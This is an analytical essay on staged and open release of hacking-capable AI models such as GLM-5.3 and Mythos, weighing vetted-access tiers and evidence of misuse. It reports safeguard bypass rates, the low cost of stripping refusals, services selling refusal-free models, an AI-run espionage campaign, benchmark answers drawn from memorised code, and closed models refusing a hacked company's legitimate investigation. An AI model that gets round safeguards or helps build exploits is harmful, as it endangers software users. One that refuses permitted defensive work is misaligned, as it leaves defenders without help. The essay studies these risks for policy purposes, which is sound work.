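Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed releasing a model's weights for safety reasons before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, during the delay. The release therefore resembled GPT-2's for a few days, until Z.AI published the full weights on 28 August.

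| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limited access | 7 April, about 50 organisations | By April, vetted defenders | 14 August, selected security partners |
| Public access | 9 June, with most hacking requests blocked | Versions with more safeguards | 28 August, as downloadable weights |
| What stays restricted | Mythos 5 and its successors | Versions with fewer safeguards | Nothing |
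| Results | More than 10,000 serious flaws found by partners; 75 of 530 reported open-source flaws fixed by 22 May | In June, Axios was still waiting to see what vetted users would achieve | More than 2,400 flaws found by GLM models, according to Z.AI |

The results are hard to compare because the companies count different things over different periods, but the difference in what stays restricted is clearer. Z.AI had promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it could enforce this only on its own service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.AI acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the published weights.

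### Two proposals for tiers

Some researchers and companies want to make staging the normal route to open release. Thinking Machines proposes choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, such as a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders. It considers both whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become acceptable once companies have fixed the flaws it can find. The company adds that the stages have to move quickly, or defenders will be learning from an outdated model.

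*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also proposes keeping most models open, but letting only approved researchers download the most dangerous ones. It compares this to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which vet applicants before sharing data. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that prevents them from copying the weights. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds between tiers, whereas Thinking Machines mostly describes choices a developer makes for itself.

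Approved downloads are the weakest part of this proposal, because each one creates another copy that could leak, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Solaiman calls such approval requirements unreliable because researchers share files with colleagues, though she thinks they still make models harder to get. A sandbox avoids this problem and would be enough for many experiments, but it is less suitable for a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines. Özcan and colleagues concede that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

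### How staging fails

A stage can be too short for anyone to learn much from it. Z.AI's delay lasted 14 days, the average time open-source maintainers took to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If a partner had used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw on the first day, and the maintainer had taken the average time, the fix would have been ready on the day the weights came out, and users would still have had to install it. Two weeks may have been enough to test the safeguards on Z.AI's own service, but those safeguards don't protect against someone who has the weights.

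Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 shows the problem with criteria that outsiders can't check. On 22 May the company wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos, and it repeated this on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It released Fable 5 on 9 June. It may have finished the safeguards that week, since it had said it was working on them as fast as it could. But it had not announced what test they would have to pass, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved or the standard had dropped.

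The early users were also the wrong people to test those safeguards. Glasswing's partners had permission to use Mythos Preview for security work, so they had no reason to trick it into helping them. Their nine weeks of use could show how good the model was at finding flaws, but not how well a filter would resist attempts by the public to get around it. Anthropic had planned for this by trying new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. Even so, the government learned of a way around Fable 5's filter within three days of its release. Inviting a few hundred people to attack the filter before launch, with a reward for each success, would test it better than adding more friendly users.

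Competitors can make a stage pointless by releasing something similar before it ends. The Brown students did this to GPT-2, for a sum many companies could afford. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories tell each other more about their plans, because the effect of one release often depends on the others. They had struggled to do this themselves, and groups replicating GPT-2 mostly didn't share their progress. Competition has since become much stronger, and companies that coordinate their release dates may also face problems under competition law. A developer can still plan for rivals by making the first stage useful to defenders from the start, so that defenders benefit even if the stage ends early.

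Finally, a developer may take the last step regardless of what the earlier ones reveal. OpenAI said in August 2019 that misuse of the third version could change its plans for the fourth, but Z.AI announced a rough date for publishing GLM-5.3's weights before its partners had finished testing the model. Z.AI might have postponed the release if they had found something alarming, but it had told customers to expect the weights and had a reputation for openness to protect. One way to check whether the earlier stages can affect the final release is to ask the developer which result would make it cancel that release.

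### Are small defenders shut out?

The most common complaint about trusted access is that it favours large firms. Anthropic's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so their smaller competitors had reason to feel disadvantaged. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. By June a little over 200 had it, although Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Z.AI used the complaint to promote GLM-5.3, saying small security teams and open-source developers shouldn't have to depend on a few closed providers.

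Strict safeguards can also stop defenders from using a model in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the leading American models had refused its requests.

For most small organisations, however, access to the model matters less than access to the fixes. A dentist's office doesn't look for flaws in Windows, but it benefits when Microsoft finds and fixes them. If there are only 50 places, giving them to the companies with the most widely used software probably protects the most people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, an attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

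That defence doesn't work for small security firms, or for volunteers whose code runs inside other products. To help them, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations in April, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits. But the help came late. Moonshot promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, by 4 November. The first Glasswing partners had 211 days with a Mythos model before that date, business customers had 75 days with Claude Security, and a small team that had to wait for the October programme had at most 29 days.

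Vetting will always be harder on small applicants. If 10,000 people apply, 20 of them criminals, a check that stops 90% of the criminals but also rejects 10% of the honest applicants will admit two criminals and turn away about 1,000 defenders. Those defenders will mostly be people without a well-known employer or a public record of their work. But the process can be quick. AppSec Santa describes Claude blocking a request in the morning and Anthropic approving the application that afternoon.

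A developer would make vetting fairer by publishing the admission criteria, reserving places for small teams and letting an outside body hear appeals. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation could eventually run work like Project Glasswing. Products that return only fixes need much less vetting because the user never controls the model. A developer could therefore offer them to small teams within weeks of the first stage, instead of after four and a half months.

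## Comparing release decisions with what followed: open models and cyberattacks in 2026

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, 143 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. By Anthropic's measurements, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Supporters and critics of open weights had both said publicly what they expected from such a release, so their predictions can be compared with what happened. Tests show fairly clearly what GLM-5.3 can do, but it is much harder to find out what people have done with it.

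### GLM-5.3's abilities and safeguards

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from post-training. Z.AI writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The company must have expected some improvement, since Axios reports that it had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

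In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a study Anthropic published on 29 September, cites this finding and compares the model with Mythos Preview.

One of Anthropic's tests was ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws that government testers had also given Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be chance. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that on 100 tasks involving other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic treats this as a threshold the older models hadn't reached. But with only 100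 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 1% would score zero more than a third of the time.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large jump, reporting on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Scores can be compared safely only within one study. Z.AI reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, more than four times Anthropic's figure. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while the benchmark also measures partial progress, such as making the program crash.

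The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes a test in which the model had to spot flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models. A model that remembers the original can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original code. Scores on such tests may therefore overstate how well a model finds new flaws.

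But memory can't explain everything. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues also tested the safeguards. Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which sells Claude, benefits from this comparison. But Irregular's model did not refuse any requests either.

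The bypass rate matters little for someone who has the weights and the skill to change them, since Vonk estimates that removing the refusals entirely costs about $1,200. It matters more for people who use the model through a host, or who download it but lack the skill to change it.

Anthropic's study describes GLM-5.3 as unlike other frontier models in lacking meaningful safeguards. This contrast holds for the leading closed models but not for other open ones. CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. The main change in August was that this help had become better.

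### The calmer verdict on Kimi K3

Five weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out, the UK and US government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, had been much less alarmed by Kimi K3. It had built no complete exploits and had finished the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best closed models. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it a way in.

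The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The results therefore show that Kimi K3 was less capable than the best closed models, but not that it was less useful to a criminal, who would have to get around the closed models' safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The testers called their results preliminary because they had run only a few benchmarks.

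The July result was right about Kimi K3, as far as anyone can tell. It was a poor guide to open models in general, because by the end of August people could download one that did build complete exploits. A developer or government that relies on such a test should set a date after which it stops relying on the result.

### Lambert's claim of 6 October

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, has long argued for open models. In April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he criticised what he saw as fearmongering about open weights in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. But the post also called an open model of Mythos's class a more nuanced case than earlier ones, because the danger to computer systems was real and present, while warnings about GPT-4 had been more hypothetical.

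On 6 October he went further, writing that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, its weights had been out for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought a Mythos release would have led to more incidents, but that these would have looked like an acceleration rather than a step change in risk. Blanco (2026) likewise noted in *GLM-5.3* that, as of that date, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

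The claim was better than most in this debate because it was specific enough to be proved wrong. But 39 days is a short time for criminals to set up a large model, learn to use it and carry out an attack, and for the victim to notice and decide to report it.

A bigger problem is that by September, companies had spent months fixing the flaws that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview. If attackers had received the same model on the day of its announcement in April, all of those flaws would still have been open. We would expect a quiet September whether the model had never been very dangerous or the defenders' head start had worked. Lambert's evidence therefore supports his view of GLM-5.3 better than his view of an accidental release in April.

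### The flaws of October

Two weeks later, a series of serious flaws that some people called "Black October" became public. The best-known were two critical flaws, called PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October. Security researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Serious flaws also became public in GitLab, a platform that many companies use to store their code.

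Word of the PHP flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) had no reports of mass exploitation.

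The October news was mostly about software flaws rather than attacks or damage. When a researcher finds a critical flaw and the developers fix it, the number of known flaws rises but the software becomes safer. A record month for disclosures may therefore be a bad sign about the state of old software but a good sign that defenders are finding the flaws. The emergency still required people to install fixes on an enormous number of servers within days, and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report that incident responders were under strain.

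### What Lambert changed his mind about

Lambert received a lot of criticism after the PHP flaws became public. In the 25 October podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), he and his colleague Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong. He published a longer answer five days later.

He largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. His main regret was the word "fine", which he wrote was suitable for someone who already expected trouble from AI but understated what was coming to someone who didn't. He now expected that the software industry would have to make expensive and difficult changes to how it works, and he gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He still thought that people would muddle through.

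Lambert collected some of the warnings from April to show what he was arguing against. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout could be severe. Critics had told Lambert that nobody in the field had really predicted a disaster, but Wiblin's statement shows that somebody had.

Lambert also used a Firefox exploit built with GLM-5.3 to argue that finding a flaw is only one step, since the attacker still has to put up a malicious website and get people to visit it. The point is fair for any single exploit, but it depends on the other steps staying hard. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues that most cybercrime isn't held back by any one task and that an AI agent could help with many tasks, from breaking into a network to running scams. If he is right, an open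 model would make several of these steps easier at once.

By the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert mentions the case but gives it little weight because such companies have suffered big thefts for many years. That seems right, since the case provides no evidence about open weights unless it is linked to a model.

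The correction makes Lambert's position more reasonable but harder to test. Events could contradict "no step change", but quite a lot of harm would be compatible with an expensive period of adjustment. A prediction based on GLM-5.3 also doesn't necessarily apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the UK's AISI judged in December to be about as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

### Which model did the attackers use?

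The October PHP flaws are weak evidence against open weights, because the researchers who found them used closed models. The findings show that AI can find flaws in old code. An attacker with a good enough open model might have found the same flaws, but nobody has shown that any attacker did.

Open models could still have mattered after the disclosure, by helping attackers work out the exploit from the published fixes. Anyone who exploited PHP2Shell in the following days may have used GLM-5.3, a closed model, or no model at all. The owner of a hacked server sees the traffic and perhaps the attacker's code, but neither reliably shows which model, if any, helped write the code.

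The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence too, although how weak depends on how much harm one is trying to rule out. Suppose that each serious attack with an open model has a 10% chance of being publicly traced to that model within a few months. The 10% is invented, but it gives a sense of scale:

| Serious attacks using the model | Chance that nobody publicly traces any of them |
|---|---|
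| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

Finding no traced attacks would make 50 such attacks very unlikely but would be only weak evidence against five. If the chance of tracing each attack were only 1%, there would be about a 60% chance of tracing none of 50 attacks.

However, people would notice a true catastrophe, such as the collapse of power grids or payment systems in many countries, even if they couldn't identify the model involved. Lambert therefore has good reason to say that the worst predictions haven't come true so far. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence that GLM-5.3 has done little harm. By early December, the best evidence about the model was still its performance in tests.

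### What providers can see

A provider can learn much more about the misuse of a hosted model than of an open one, as one campaign shows. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude and traced it to a group that it believed worked for the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attempts against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few points.

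Over the following ten days Anthropic investigated the campaign, banned the accounts, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It could do this because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. The group had already broken into some organisations before Anthropic detected it, so monitoring only limited the campaign. But the victims found out, and the public learned that such attacks were possible. If the group had used a private copy of an open model, the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves, and probably nobody would know how much of the work a model had done.

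Documented cases of misuse will tend to involve closed models, even if attackers use open ones just as often, because closed models have providers who look for misuse and sometimes publish what they find. A simple count of known incidents would therefore make open models look safer than they are.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June, that monitoring also deters attackers. Until that release, he says, attackers who wanted a capable AI agent had to use one whose provider kept records. Those records could later expose their methods, goals and targets, even if they used fake accounts. Saxe thinks this risk discouraged attackers from using AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed it because a group could run the model privately on eight H200s. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported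 similar concerns among other security researchers.

The espionage campaign is some evidence against strong deterrence, since a state-backed group used Claude even though its use was recorded, but the group may have had no good alternative in 2025. A commenter on Saxe's post was surprised that criminals hadn't adopted DeepSeek's V4 models as widely as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and wondered whether large models were still too difficult to run. If so, hardware requirements may have delayed attackers more than the fear of being watched did.

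Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to open models without safeguards, as they already sell stolen passwords and malware. Some companies now sell such access openly. The links to Lambert's October podcast include two that offer API access to open models with the refusals removed. Such companies have customers with legitimate uses, including security testers, and could keep records. Black-market sellers wouldn't keep records, and nobody knows how large such a market is.

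Saxe doesn't conclude that governments should ban open models. He thinks attackers will get capable agents anyway and wants defenders to adopt AI faster, even if some attackers also get access to the best hosted models. He especially criticized the US government order that led Anthropic to shut down Mythos 5 in June, because the model's providers monitored it around the clock. Tom Uren made a similar argument in Lawfare that month, calling the effort to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to focus on making systems harder to attack.

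### What defenders gained

The clearest example of an open model helping a defender is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after closed models had refused. Investigating an attack involves reading malicious code and asking how it works, so a defender's requests can look like an attacker's. A closed model's provider can solve part of this problem by vetting defenders in advance, but a company that has just been hacked may not have time to apply. If the company runs its own copy of an open model, it doesn't risk being refused during the emergency.

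For routine work, the evidence is mostly about cost. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* compares models at finding flaws in code:

| | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real flaws found | 13.9% | 14.3% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 81.6% | 68.0% |
| Cost per real flaw found | $0.15 | $1.04 |

GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8 both missed about 86% of the flaws. Finding 1,000 real flaws would cost a company about $150 with GLM-5.3 and $1,040 with Opus 4.8, a difference of less than a week's wages for a programmer. The false alarms probably matter more, because a person has to check each one. For those 1,000 flaws, GLM-5.3 would produce about 225 false alarms and Opus 4.8 about 470.

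Semgrep, which sells security software, ran the test itself. In the same comparison, the older GLM-5.2 found slightly more flaws than GLM-5.3, so GLM-5.3's extra skill at building exploits apparently didn't make it better at this defensive task. A company that wanted an open model only for scanning code could have kept using GLM-5.2.

Z.AI also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with GLM-5.3, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Since Z.AI hosts the service, it could have offered this benefit without publishing the weights.

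### Epoch AI's study of the patch gap

Epoch AI's Firefox study looked at the patch gap, the time between publishing a fix and getting it onto users' machines. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that this period matters because much of the real harm from hacking comes from flaws that developers have already disclosed but many people haven't patched.

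Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships the new version. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the current version and the public information available at the time, and the model identified the security fixes and built an attack without further help. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that this worked against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Firefox has 200 million users, according to Ament and colleagues.

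Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours to build. An attacker who started on the day each version came out would have had a working attack for at least 28 of those 40 days, even if every attack took the full 48 hours, at a total cost of around $6,000. All six versions came out after GLM-5.3's weights, so the model can't have memorised the attacks.

The researchers also tried GLM-5.3 on Chrome and failed, despite spending about $100,000, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). A model can therefore be a serious threat to one program but not, so far, to another that does the same job. A stronger model may succeed against Chrome.

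The study also helped defenders. Every attack relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Epoch AI also advised developers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, and to avoid publishing several fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws. Outsiders could do this work without permission because the weights were public. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on whether a criminal had done the same thing first, which again nobody would necessarily know.

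### Predictions and results

The people making predictions on both sides had interests at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, while Z.AI wants people to use its models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. Lawfare quotes an unnamed source who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open models every three to five months.

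| Who and when | Prediction | Situation in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Such abilities will soon spread, and the fallout could be severe | They spread in under five months; the fallout has been costly but not clearly tied to open models |
| Rob Wiblin, April | Mythos in criminal hands would be a disaster | Criminals can download models of similar ability; no disaster on that scale |
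| Saxe, June | A black market in access to open models; highly automated attacks, probably in 2026 | Companies sell access to models without refusals; the extent of criminal use is unknown |
| Uren, June | Nobody can keep such models from bad actors | GLM-5.3 is available to anyone who can run it |
| Lambert, 6 October | More incidents, but no step change | Consistent with events so far |

The predictions about how fast the ability would spread have held up well. Those about harm are harder to score because most had no date and no number. A prediction that harm "could be severe" can't turn out false, and "disaster" could mean a bad month for website owners or a collapse of the banking system. Wiblin's warning also concerned a scenario that never happened, in which criminals got a model in April, before defenders had prepared.

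### Records a developer should keep

Most of this uncertainty was avoidable. A developer that wants to know whether its release was a good decision has to start collecting evidence before the release, because it can't reconstruct some of that evidence later.

1. **A dated prediction with numbers.** Before publishing the weights, the developer should write down what it expects over the next six months and what would show that the release was a mistake. For example, it might expect no more than two confirmed attacks in which the model did most of the work. If Z.AI had written down how good it expected GLM-5.3 to be at hacking, outsiders could see how far off "faster than we expected" was.

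2. **The situation before the release.** Useful figures include how many flaws attackers exploit each month and how soon attacks follow a published fix. Public lists of exploited flaws, such as the one kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, provide some of this. Suppose attackers normally exploit 40 new flaws a month. Chance alone moves that number by about six in a typical month, so a rise to 44 would be invisible, while a rise to 60 would stand out. The developer could therefore detect a step change fairly quickly but might never detect a small acceleration.

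3. **A comparison group.** If attacks on all software rise together, closed models or better reporting may be responsible. GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox but not Chrome in Epoch AI's tests, so a rise in real attacks on Firefox alone would be more suspicious. It still wouldn't be proof, because a closed model might have the same strengths.

4. **The tested model and the full results.** The developer should keep the exact version that it tested, including the one with its refusals removed, together with the number of attempts and the budget for each. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a later score differs because the model improved or because the test did.

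5. **Misuse of the hosted version.** Z.AI runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers too and can count the accounts it bans and the attacks it detects there. Other companies that host the model could report the same figures in the same format. None of this covers private copies, so the developer should publish the totals as a minimum.

6. **Incidents, graded by the strength of the link.** A case in which investigators recover the model from an attacker's server should count for more than one in which the code merely looks machine-written. The list should include attacks that turned out to involve a different model. It should also record whether an existing model could have done the same work.

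7. **Benefits, measured as carefully as harm.** These include flaws that defenders found with the model, how many of them developers fixed, and cases like Hugging Face's in which closed models refused. The developer should note which of these needed the weights and which a hosted service could have provided.

8. **A date for the review.** Three months is enough to catch a disaster but probably too short for court cases and investigations to reveal how attackers worked. A second review after a year would catch some of those. The developer can't withdraw the weights by then, but it can still decide differently about its next model, and should say in advance which findings would lead it to do so.
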